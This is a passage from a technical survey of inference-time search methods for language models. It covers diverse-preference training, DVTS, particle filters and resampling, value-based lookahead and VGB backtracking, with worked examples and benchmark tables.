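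R(S) = average over w of max over y in S of (w₁·r₁(y) + w₂·r₂(y) + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the components, and w is a random set of weights that add up to 1. For each weighting, only the best answer in the set counts.

Suppose answer A scores (1, 0) on two components, B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.6, 0.6). Training on the plain average of the components favours C, which averages 0.6, while A and B each average 0.5. Under R, a set of copies of C is still worth 0.6, but A and B together are worth 0.75, because one of them does well under almost any weighting. All three together are worth 0.76. If the set had room for only two answers, the objective would therefore leave out C, the best answer under equal weights. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that this can't happen once the set has room for every answer that is best under some range of weightings.

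They compared VPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, which here used one fixed weighting. They also compared it with Max@k, which trained on the best of several separate answers, and Multi-RLVR, which trained on several answers in a row with a fixed weighting. The table gives the highest reward among 3 or 30 candidates, using the weighting that GRPO trained on. Diversity is the average distance between the candidates' reward components.

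| Model | Reading, best of 3 | Best of 30 | Diversity | Mazes, best of 3 | Best of 30 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.634 | 0.341 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
| GRPO | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.054 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| Max@k | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.175 | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.671 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.814 | 0.420 | 0.436 | 0.187 |
| VPO | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.587 | 0.512 | 0.593 | 1.006 |

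On mazes, GRPO's candidates were so alike that 30 were no better than three. VPO gained more from extra candidates, and with 30 it did best of the trained models on both the maze and reading tasks. But high diversity alone is not enough. On the reading task, Multi-RLVR's candidates were more diverse than VPO's, yet it did much worse.

On mazes, the untrained model did better than all the trained ones when given 30 candidates. VPO therefore preserves only part of the variety that training removes, although it needs fewer candidates to reach a decent score.

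On competitive programming problems, the VPO model did worse than the GRPO model without search, when each had a single attempt, but overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly revises earlier programs, on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model kept finding new solutions over 200 rounds, while the GRPO model levelled off. On a dataset of general instructions, VPO did no better than training on a single score. The five reward components nearly always agreed on that dataset, so there were hardly any trade-offs for VPO's answers to cover.

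### Subtrees that never compete

Varied candidates do not help for long if one prefix's descendants fill the beam. In its own experiments in December 2024, Hugging Face found that the whole search tree collapsed onto a single step when that step received a high reward. Its remedy, Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS), splits a budget of N candidates into N/M subtrees. Within each subtree, the search draws M continuations, keeps the one with the highest PRM score, and repeats. A budget of 64 with M = 4 gives 16 subtrees.

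In the earlier example where prefix A took over the whole beam, DVTS would keep the best continuation of each of the four prefixes, with scores of 0.83, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.76. Three other lines would then remain if A contains a hidden mistake. But if A really is better, DVTS uses three quarters of the remaining computation on worse lines, because it can't move computation from one subtree to another.

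In DVTS, a larger budget adds subtrees but leaves M unchanged, so each intermediate selection still compares only M candidates. This limits how far the search can exploit errors in the PRM before the final choice among finished answers. However, DVTS doesn't make the subtrees start differently. If the base model opens 80% of its solutions the same way, about 80% of the subtrees will start that way too.

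Hugging Face tested budgets of up to 256 candidates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, ordinary beam search with a budget of 4 matched best-of-16, and with a budget of 16 it matched best-of-256. But it did worse than best-of-N on the easiest problems, especially with large budgets. DVTS did better than beam search with large budgets, mainly on easy and medium problems, but worse with small budgets. With a budget of 4 and M = 4, DVTS has only one subtree, so it can't keep separate lines of search going.

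In later comparisons, DVTS did moderately better than best-of-N. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) compared it with weighted best-of-64, which adds up the scores of identical final answers. DVTS scored 5.0 and 6.7 percentage points higher on MATH-500 with two general Llama models, but only 0.6 and 0.8 points higher with two Qwen models specialised in mathematics.

The evidence against beam search is weaker. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. DVTS solved six problems, beam search seven and best-of-N five. With so few problems, these differences could easily be due to chance.

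### Particle filters

Beam search and DVTS both drop the lower-scoring candidate every time, however small the difference. A particle filter, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, gives it a chance to survive. The method keeps N prefixes, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Propagate: extend each particle with one step drawn from the base model.
2. Weight: score each particle with the PRM and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.
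3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. A particle with a high weight may get several copies, while one with a low weight may get none.

Puri and colleagues make the weights proportional to exp(score). In the example above, the weights of the best continuations of A and B would differ by only 4%, so B would have almost as good a chance as A. Giannone and colleagues make the weights proportional to the PRM score itself, which separates high and low scores more strongly.

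Puri and colleagues' method aims to sample answers rather than find the one with the highest score. They treat the PRM's score for a step as the probability that the step is acceptable, and target the distribution of answers given that every step is accepted. This is the tilted distribution with the sum of the log step scores in place of β × reward. They argue that sampling is less sensitive to errors in the PRM than searching for the maximum, and Rohatgi and colleagues make a similar argument. In practice, Puri and colleagues' algorithm scores the whole prefix at every step, so the distribution it approximates depends on the scores at every stage.

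The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved with a budget of 64, except in the first column of results.

| Base model | One greedy answer | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

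The particle filter did best with every model, but it led DVTS by only about 2 points with the mathematics models. On AIME 2024, it solved one or two more problems than DVTS. To match the particle filter at a budget of 8, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with the smaller Llama model and 128 with the larger one.

Puri and colleagues did not run ordinary beam search, partly because Hugging Face had found DVTS better at budgets above 16. They also did not measure diversity, so their results support the method's accuracy but not their explanation that it works by keeping a varied set of candidates.

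### How resampling loses lines

The usual measure of how evenly the weights are spread is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

Eight particles with equal weights have an ESS of 8. If one has a weight of 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the squared weights sum to 0.4225 + 7 × 0.0025 = 0.44. The ESS is then 1/0.44, or about 2.3, so the eight particles are roughly equivalent to 2.3 equally weighted ones.

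After resampling, all the weights are equal again and the ESS is back to 8, but many of the particles are now copies. In the uneven case, the heavy particle gets 5.2 copies on average. Each light one survives with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, so on average about 3.4 of the original eight lines remain. The ESS right after resampling therefore doesn't measure how many different lines are left.

Resampling loses lines of search even when all particles have equal weights. With eight particles, the chance that eight independent draws miss a given one is (7/8)⁸, or 34%, so about 5.3 lines survive on average. These losses accumulate over many rounds, as they do in beam search.

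Systematic resampling avoids losing particles purely by chance. It lays the weights end to end on a line and picks particles at N evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount. A particle with weight w gets N·w copies, rounded up or down.

| Weights | ESS | Lines left, independent draws | Lines left, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0.125 | 8 | 5.3 | 8 |
| One at 0.65, seven at 0.05 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

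Systematic resampling barely helps when the weights are uneven. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) points out that a particle with N·w below 1 still disappears with probability 1 − N·w, which is 60% for each light particle here. The paper adds that a low weight partway through does not reliably predict a wrong final answer.

*Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, argues that a better reward model does not solve this, because it changes the weights but not the rule that discards low-weight particles. The argument holds for the number of lines lost, but losing them matters less if the better reward model has given low weights to prefixes that really are worse.

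### Protecting lines in a particle filter

One remedy is to resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, often N/2. The filter still multiplies each particle's weight by its new score at every step. In the uneven example, the ESS of 2.3 is below the threshold of 4, so the filter would resample. With milder differences in weight, every line would continue.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested different resampling thresholds. Its filter uses no reward model and targets the base model's distribution raised to the power α = 4, so the results may differ for PRM scores. With 64 particles on MATH-500, it solved 76.2% of problems with a resampling threshold of N/2. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points when it never resampled and by 1.0 point with the threshold at N. Too little resampling was worse than too much because particles that had fallen far behind kept using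 computation. Even with the N/2 threshold and systematic resampling, only about 14 of the 64 lines survived a typical resampling.

The weights can also start out more equal. Azizi and colleagues raised α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, which improved accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Giannone and colleagues do something similar with PRM scores, because they found that the PRM overrated unfinished solutions and spread their weights too widely. When the ESS falls to half of N or less during the first half of a search, their filter divides the log-scores by

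T = (N / ESS) · (1 − share of steps completed)

or by 1 if T is smaller than that. At the start of the uneven example, T is about 3.5. The heavy particle's weight drops from 0.65 to 0.23, and the ESS rises from 2.3 to 7.3 before any resampling takes place.

This change, which Giannone and colleagues call entropic particle filtering, raised accuracy on a sample of MATH-500 from 60.2% to 66.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 70.3% to 71.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The effect was larger on long solutions. The next table shows the percentage of AIME 2025 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved under each of two limits on answer length.

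| Method | Up to 4,000 tokens | Up to 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 13.3 | 28.8 |
| Particle filter | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| Entropic particle filter | 18.9 | 38.9 |

The ordinary particle filter lost its lead over best-of-N on longer answers, as one would expect if each round of resampling removes some lines of search. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the pattern needs more evidence.

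Giannone and colleagues write that their entropic filter helps most with few particles, but some of their results suggest the opposite. On AIME 2024 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 17.1% against the ordinary filter's 11.2% in an average that favours large budgets, but 5.6% against 7.0% in one that favours small budgets. This is plausible, since two or four particles contain few lines of search to protect. They also compared six responses per question and found that the entropic filter's responses differed more in wording and meaning.

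Neither method brings back a line that the filter has already lost. Rejuvenation moves create new variety after resampling, and *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses them in reward-guided decoding. A move proposes a changed version of a particle and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which leaves the target distribution unchanged. Suppose the move cuts a prefix at a random point and the base model rewrites the rest to the same length. For the tilted distribution, the chance of accepting the new version is exp(β × change in reward), capped at 1. With β = log 4, the filter always accepts a rewrite that scores higher and has a 50% chance of accepting one that scores half a point lower.

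Such moves can separate identical copies, but they are slow because each one must finish before the next can start on the same text. Azizi and colleagues found that sampling with Metropolis–Hastings moves alone took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary decoding on MATH-500, compared with 1.5 to 3.1 times for their particle filter. A filter that uses only a few moves would take an intermediate amount of time.

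Puri and colleagues tried running several independent filters in parallel, which applies the idea behind DVTS to particles. One line of search can then take over its own filter but not the whole search. On 100 MATH-500 problems, filters of 16 particles each did better overall than one large filter with the same total number of particles.

### Costs and the kind of diversity protected

SemDiD and VPO keep the candidate pool diverse, and DVTS keeps several lines of search separate within one run. None of them ensures that a second run on the same prompt returns a different answer. Particle filters can lose most of their separate lines within a run but still return different answers across runs.

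Suppose the base model begins half of its solutions with opening X and half with opening Y, and the PRM scores both equally until the end, when it gives slightly higher scores to answers that started with X. DVTS with eight subtrees has both openings in 99% of runs, so it nearly always returns X. A particle filter with eight particles will probably have lost one opening by the end of a long solution, but either is equally likely to be lost, so about half of the runs return X and half return Y. The particle filter's answers therefore vary more across runs, even though each DVTS run produces a more varied pool of candidates.

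Azizi and colleagues choose the filter's final answer by drawing one particle at random according to the weights. Giannone and colleagues instead return the particle with the highest PRM score, which removes some of the variety between runs. Azizi and colleagues also ran their whole method up to 16 times per problem. At least one run was correct on about 98% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 90% for a model fine-tuned with GRPO, so the runs did not all fail in the same way. However, each run used 64 particles, so 16 runs take far more computation than 16 answers from the fine-tuned model.

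DVTS generates no more candidates than a beam search with the same budget, and VPO's main drawbacks are extra training and weaker single answers. For particle filters, Giannone and colleagues measured the average time per AIME 2024 problem on one GPU, with a budget of 32. Best-of-N took 117 seconds, beam search 185, the ordinary filter 198 and the entropic filter 272. Best-of-N could draw more than twice as many answers in the time the entropic filter takes, so comparisons at an equal number of particles favour the filters.

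Whether this protection is worth paying for also depends on how varied the base model is. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, consider a budget of N attempts, part of which goes to finding different approaches and the rest to refining the best one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts overall, but in 30% of those that use one particular approach. Their formula allows up to

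1 − log(1 − 0.1) / log(1 − 0.3) = 0.70

of the budget for finding that approach before plain repeated sampling becomes better. With 16 attempts, that is 11. If the model uses the approach in 20% of its attempts, 11 attempts will include it 91% of the time. If it uses the approach only 10% of the time, a 90% chance takes 22 attempts, more than the whole budget. The calculation is generous to refinement, because it assumes that the search recognises the best approach as soon as it appears.

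One test of this search used eight versions of three model families on 1,024 very hard mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The search kept the six most distinct of 32 short openings and used the remaining attempts to refine unsuccessful answers that began with them. Compared with repeated sampling, coverage mostly improved or stayed level for fine-tuned models, whose attempts tend to be alike. For models that had only been pretrained, coverage was similar or lower, since committing to six openings excluded approaches that further sampling might have found.

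## Estimating where a partial answer leads: approximate lookahead

Beam search and particle filters usually evaluate a prefix by its scores so far. But a prefix with a low score may lead to better answers than one with a high score. Lookahead instead evaluates a prefix by its likely continuations. Exact lookahead would solve the sampling problem, but practical versions only estimate it, and their errors affect both the quality and the diversity of the output.

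### What exact lookahead would achieve

As before, let V(prefix) be the average of exp(β·r) over the base model's completions of a prefix. Every completion begins with some next token v, so V(prefix) is also an average over next tokens:

V(prefix) = Σ π_base(v | prefix) · V(prefix + v)

Suppose a method picks each token with probability proportional to its base probability times the value of the extended prefix. These products add up to V(prefix), so

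P(v | prefix) = π_base(v | prefix) · V(prefix + v) / V(prefix)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these fractions. The value on top of each fraction cancels the value at the bottom of the next, leaving only the last value divided by the first. The last value is exp(β·r(y)), because a finished answer has no other completion, and the first is Z. The product is therefore π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y))/Z, the tilted distribution.

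In the earlier example, two openings are equally likely. One leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the other always leads to 1. With exact values at β = log 4, the method picks the first opening 68% of the time, and after that opening it picks the answer worth 2 with probability 16/17. Over many runs, it therefore returns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with frequencies of 64%, 32% and 4%. These are exactly the tilted probabilities, so the output is as diverse as the tilted distribution even though the method carries only one prefix forward.

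Exact values also save much computation. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. With 32 letters, about one string in 430,000 is correct. A method with exact values rejects each c as it appears, so it needs 1.5 draws per letter on average, or 48 in total.

### Approximating the value

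A learned value function predicts V from the prefix alone, without generating more text, but it is least reliable on prefixes unlike those in its training data. Training usually relies on the base model's completions, while the tilted distribution may favour prefixes that the base model rarely generates. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an extreme case with 40-token answers. The ratio of true to estimated value, averaged over the base model's prefixes, is within about a millionth of 1. Yet half of the target's probability is on a single answer, and the estimates give no information about which one.

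Another approach is to let the base model finish the prefix J times and average the results. If each completion has a 50% chance of being correct, the estimated success rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / J), which is 0.18 for eight completions and 0.35 for two. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. With eight completions each, a prefix with a true success rate of 0.4 gets a higher estimate than one with a rate of 0.6 in 14% of comparisons, and the two tie in another 14%.

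Choosing the highest estimate from a large pool inflates it further. If 16 prefixes all have a 50% success rate, the one with the highest estimate appears to succeed about 80% of the time. This is the selection effect described earlier for reward-model scores, but here it occurs even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

A large β makes the estimate noisier, because V then depends mostly on rare, high-reward completions. Suppose 1% of completions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, with β = log 400. The true value of V is 4.99. If we sample eight continuations, there is a 92% chance that none of them earns the reward, and the estimate is then 1. Otherwise it is about 51 or more. The estimate is correct on average, but each individual estimate is far too low or far too high.

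The continuations can also stop after a fixed number of tokens, and a PRM or value function then scores the text so far. This takes less compute, but it misses any mistake that only becomes visible after the cutoff.

This comparison of compute uses a 512-token answer split into eight blocks, with eight candidates per block. Each candidate gets its own lookahead, except in the last block, where the candidates already complete the answer.

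| Source of the value | Tokens generated | Equivalent number of complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value function | 4,096 | 8 |
| Eight continuations of 64 tokens | 32,768 | 64 |
| Eight continuations to the end | 118,784 | 232 |

Lookahead with full continuations should therefore beat best-of-232, not just best-of-8, to justify the compute it uses. Applying it to every token instead of every block would mean generating as much text as roughly 16,000 answers.

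*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* tested lookahead with a short horizon in 2024. Its search extended each candidate by up to k further steps, always taking the most probable token, and rated the candidate by the PRM's score at the end of the extension. Each candidate required generating up to k + 1 steps instead of one. At equal compute, lookahead generally did worse than simpler searches, which could try more candidates. The PRM already estimated success rates, so a few more steps may have added little information.

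### Adding lookahead to a particle filter

*Sampling for Quality* uses a more selective version. Its target multiplies the base model's probabilities by a reward factor ψ at each stage of the answer. The prefix-only weight is the product of the factors so far. The lookahead weight multiplies this product by L, the average product of all the factors still to come. If L is exact, the filter's target at each stage is the final target's distribution over prefixes.

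When only finished answers have a reward, for example, every earlier factor is 1, so prefix-only weights give no guidance until the end and the filter reduces to soft best-of-N. With lookahead, L equals V, and the filter can favour promising prefixes from the start.

The basic estimate of L averages J sampled continuations:

L̂ = (1/J) · Σ (product of the future reward factors along continuation j)

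The experiments use J = 2 and stop the continuations at a horizon. Their target also raises the base model's probabilities to the power 4, so the estimate corrects for the likelihood of each continuation.

*Sampling for Quality* proves that exact lookahead gives the best possible prediction of a particle's final weight, measured by mean squared error. Prefix-only weights add an error that depends on (L − 1)², while estimated lookahead adds one that shrinks as 1/J. But resampling depends only on relative weights. If L is 0.5 for every prefix, the prefix-only weights are all twice as high as they should be, but this doesn't affect which particles survive. The benefit of lookahead for resampling therefore depends on how much L differs between competing prefixes, and on whether two continuations are enough to detect the difference.

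The full method applies lookahead at only one point:

1. Sixteen particles each generate a block of text, and the filter updates their weights from the rewards so far.
2. If the effective sample size is too low, the filter resamples.
3. For each duplicated particle with a low reward, the base model proposes a new version of the last block.
4. The filter estimates L for the old and new versions, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

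Each such particle gets two attempts, which require up to eight continuations in total. The method therefore uses lookahead to choose which replacements to accept, not which particles survive resampling. This could make the particles more varied, since accepted replacements turn copies into different texts, but the study did not measure diversity.

The table compares the method with a particle filter that uses the same rewards and the same number of particles. HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems, and this version of GPQA has 198 difficult science questions. The figures are the percentages of problems solved, first without the method's additions and then with them.

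| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 → 79.0 | 78.7 → 87.8 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 → 78.2 | 75.0 → 85.4 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 → 60.4 | 62.8 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

On HumanEval, the gains are 9.1, 10.4 and 15.3 percentage points. *Sampling for Quality* attributes them to lookahead, but the simpler filter lacks the rejuvenation moves as well as lookahead. Replacing weak duplicates might help even if the acceptance rule did not use future rewards. Testing a filter with prefix-only rejuvenation would separate the two effects.

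Generating more text does not seem to explain the gains by itself. On half of HumanEval, the simpler filter levelled off at about 73% as the number of particles rose to 128, while the full method reached 94% using around 144,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-N also levelled off at 73%, but it chose programs by their probability under the base model, whereas the filters ran unit tests during generation. If those are the same tests HumanEval uses for grading, a fairer best-of-N baseline would return any program that passes them, and its accuracy would equal the share of problems for which at least one sampled program passes.

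### Lookahead with likelihood in place of reward

Some methods look ahead without a reward model. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) aims to sample whole answers from the base model's distribution raised to a power α, usually 4. The method raises each token's probability to the power α, then multiplies it by an estimate of the sum of its possible continuations' probabilities, each raised to the same power. In the experiments, it works on blocks of tokens, with eight continuations for each of eight candidates.

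Their toy example compares this with low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. A model answering 2 + 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60%. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%. Low-temperature sampling with α = 4 reduces the share of plans from 40% to 16.5%, because guessing is the more likely first step. The power distribution raises it from 40% to 55%, because planning and then answering correctly is the most likely full sequence.

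In this example, lookahead raises the chance of a right answer without reducing diversity. That chance is 86% under the power distribution and 74% with low-temperature sampling, but the entropy over complete sequences is almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.96. Lookahead changes which sequences the model favours and keeps the choice between the two openings more balanced.

In practice, lookahead produced slightly more repetition than low-temperature sampling. Ji and colleagues generated eight answers to each of 100 MATH500 problems and measured how often final answers repeated. The duplicate rate was 62.5% with lookahead, 58.3% with low-temperature sampling and 83.3% for a model fine-tuned with GRPO. Some extra repetition is desirable here, because correct answers to the same problem are identical.

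*The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests lookahead more cleanly. It uses a particle filter for the same kind of power target and changes only the resampling weights. One version has no lookahead, another uses two short continuations per prefix, and a third uses a small network trained to imitate the continuations. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with up to 32 particles.

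| Model | Benchmark | No lookahead | Continuations | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| | HumanEval | 62.2 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| | GPQA | 32.3 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| | HumanEval | 56.1 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| | GPQA | 35.4 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| | HumanEval | 51.2 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
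| | GPQA | 33.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

Both kinds of lookahead raise scores by about 2.4 points on average, far less than the HumanEval gains in *Sampling for Quality*. The two experiments use different targets, so the comparison does not show how much of the larger gain came from rejuvenation, but it does suggest that lookahead alone has a modest and uneven effect. Each figure comes from a single run, and a GPQA score has a standard error of over 3 points, so the 10.6-point GPQA gain may be partly luck. The learned version does about as well as the continuations and uses less compute.

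Nguyen and colleagues also derive a formula for when lookahead reduces the filter's sampling error. The formula requires more than a positive correlation between the estimate and the true future value, although they interpret it to mean that any such correlation will help. Suppose two prefixes look equally good so far, but one deserves four times the weight of the other. An estimated ratio of 4 removes the error. A ratio of 16 leaves it as large as with no lookahead, and a more extreme ratio makes it worse, even though the estimate ranks the prefixes correctly. Their filter uses the square root of each estimate, which would turn a ratio of 16 into 4, a sensible precaution with only two continuations per prefix.

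### How small errors build up

A value function can be nearly right at every step and still produce the wrong distribution over long answers. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the strings of *a*, *b* and *c*. The correct method writes *a* and *b* equally often and never *c*. If the value function overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%, sampling with these values produces *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

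This hardly matters for one letter, but the bias is in the same direction at every letter. Total variation distance measures the mismatch between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never produce the same output. Here the distance is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. For short strings, it grows in proportion to the error times the square root of the length.

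The strings are almost as varied as they should be, since the entropy per letter drops only from 0.693 to 0.692. Output diversity can therefore look normal even when a method samples from the wrong distribution.

In another example, the value function is one token late, giving each prefix the true value from before its last token. The base model writes 0 and 1 equally often, while the target distribution writes 1 about 73% of the time. Both possible next tokens get the same value, so sampling returns the base model's distribution unchanged, even though every estimate is within a factor of two of the truth. The late values contain useful information about the previous token, but the method can no longer change that token.

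Errors do not accumulate in this way if the values are consistent, meaning that each prefix's value is exactly the average of the values of its extensions. A consistent function may represent the wrong reward, but that reward stays the same at every step. The running ratio between a fine-tuned model's probabilities and those of its base model is consistent by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why implicit value functions based on such ratios often guide individual tokens better than a separately trained network. TreeBoN's scorer uses a similar ratio.

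Beam search can fail even when it scores prefixes by their exact values. In the earlier counterexample, the base model writes 40 random binary digits. An answer starting with 0 earns 1 point if its last 20 digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. An answer starting with 1 always earns 2⁻¹⁹, about two millionths of a point. The average reward after a first digit of 0 is 2⁻²⁰, half the average after a 1. Beam search therefore fills its beam with prefixes that start with 1 and ends with almost no reward.

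A sampler that weights answers by their reward starts with 0 a third of the time. In those runs, any 1 in the second half of the answer would reduce the value to zero, so the sampler writes only 0s there and earns the full point. Its average reward is about 1/3, and the best of ten runs has a 98% chance of earning the full point. As in the earlier counterexample to Controlled Decoding, the average reward undervalues an opening that later guidance could turn into a high-reward answer. FaRMA's values would avoid this failure.

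### Backtracking

If errors become visible a few tokens late, a method that can delete tokens can still correct them. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which moves back and forth along a text at random. At each prefix, it gives these weights to its possible moves:

- deleting the last token: V̂(prefix)
- adding token v: π_base(v | prefix) · V̂(prefix + v)

Here V̂ is the estimated value. With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V(prefix), which is also the weight for deleting one, so VGB deletes a token half of the time. If a prefix has an estimated value of 0.8 but its extensions average 0.2, the prefix's value was probably overestimated, and VGB deletes a token 80% of the time.

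Errors in the estimated values of unfinished prefixes cancel out if VGB runs long enough. The link between a prefix and one of its extensions has the same weight in both directions, equal to the extension's probability under the base model times its estimated value. A long random walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, with weight π_base(y)·V̂(y). If V̂ uses the actual reward for finished answers, this weight is π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)), so VGB returns finished answers in the proportions of the tilted distribution. VGB visits an overrated prefix too often, but it also leaves that prefix by deletion more often.

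The guarantee requires every estimate to be within a constant factor of the true value. The number of steps per walk then grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. VGB may also have to repeat the walk, because it can stop at an unfinished prefix. Working in blocks of tokens reduces the number of steps, because the length is then counted in blocks.

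A second guarantee holds if the average error in the values is limited over the prefixes that the target favours, even without the true final reward or accurate values for every prefix. It ensures that, for most of the target's typical answers, VGB's probability is not too far below the target's. The bound is loose. For 32 tokens and values that are typically off by a factor of two, it allows VGB to produce an answer 61,440 times less often than the target would, even after excluding answers that account for a tenth of the target's probability.

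### Accuracy and diversity on bracket strings

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on a task that let them measure both accuracy and output diversity. They trained a small model on strings of 32 balanced brackets, 80% square and 20% round. They gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which was so unusual that the model completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time. A value function trained on 10,000 completions guided the other methods, and each method generated 3,000 completions. In the table, steps are the tokens generated or moves made per completion.

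| Method | Average steps | Correct (%) | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Sampling with values, no backtracking | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Best of 4 tokens | 68 | 86.8 | 79 |
| Best of 8 tokens | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| Best of 32 tokens | 544 | 92.6 | 1 |
| Best of 32 eight-token blocks | 544 | 89.9 | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

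Choosing the best of 32 tokens at each step gave the same correct answer in about 2,800 of the 3,000 runs. A pool of 32 contains almost every plausible next token, so the method nearly always picks the highest-valued one. Accuracy was 5 points higher with eight candidates than with 32. VGB was slightly more accurate than choosing from 32 tokens and found 137 different correct answers, using fewer steps.

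Most of VGB's diversity comes from choosing at random instead of taking the maximum. Sampling with the same values but no backtracking already found 132 distinct correct answers. Backtracking raised accuracy from 58% to 93%. In a related test, the first mistake often came between the fourth and eighth brackets, and the estimated value fell soon afterwards, so a method that could delete brackets had time to correct it.

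The version with momentum, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, used a fifth as many steps. But in another test with 12 openings, it matched the target distribution no better than sampling without backtracking, while standard VGB did better on all 12. That test used the true reward for finished strings, so sampling complete strings until one was correct would have matched the target exactly. This took 604 steps on average, against 416 for VGB, though it took fewer steps than VGB on two openings. VGB's advantage should grow on longer answers, where complete samples are rarely correct.

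The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. On a code task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a valid test for a short Python function. The share of distinct outputs was 0.374 with VGB and 0.370 with sampling without backtracking, a difference about as large as the standard errors. This comparison did not include best-of-N. VGB matched the target's distribution of test lengths better than sampling without backtracking did, but not its mix of data types. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the value function used only the model's internal state at the last token instead of averaging over the tokens so far.

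Backtracking can help even without a trained value function. In another experiment, the same model had to write a sentence without the letter e. The standard method blocks every token that contains an e, and one of its sentences included "hamburgars" because it could not spell the word correctly after writing "hamburg". VGB can go back and choose another word. Using a simple rule that gives longer valid prefixes a higher value, it wrote sentences that GPT-4o-mini generally judged more coherent.

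### When lookahead widens a search and when it commits earlier

Lookahead keeps more alternatives when scores so far underrate a good opening, as with planning in the toy example, but fewer when openings look equal at first and lead to different rewards. In the earlier example, openings X and Y had equal scores until the end, and a particle filter without lookahead returned each about half of the time. If X leads to answers worth 0.2 points more, a search that keeps only the prefix with the highest exact value always drops Y at the first step. Sampling with the same values at β = log 4 still starts with Y 43% of the time.

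The effect of estimation errors on diversity depends on their source. Suppose 16 openings are equally good and the search keeps only the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates come from freshly sampled continuations, the choice is random, so different runs keep different openings. A learned value function gives an opening the same estimate every time, including any error, so the search keeps the opening it rates highest whenever that opening is in the pool. Replacing continuations with a learned estimate takes less compute, but it can make all runs narrow to the same opening.

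Better lookahead also makes errors in the reward model more harmful. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers contained an overrated flaw, best-of-4 returned a flawed answer 4% of the time. Suppose a flawed answer earns 1 point and every other answer earns 0. With exact lookahead at β = log 400, the method steers towards the flaw from the first token and returns a flawed answer 80% of the time. The outputs already match the tilted distribution, so the remedy is a smaller β or a better reward model.

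## Drafting with a small model and checking with a reward model

In the methods described so far, the base model writes every candidate, so a wider search takes proportionally more of its time. Speculative methods have a small draft model do most of the writing and use a larger target model mainly to check the drafts. Checking is much faster than writing because the target model can score a whole passage in one pass, whereas writing requires loading its weights from memory again for every new token. Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPECS* that this loading takes up most of the generation time.

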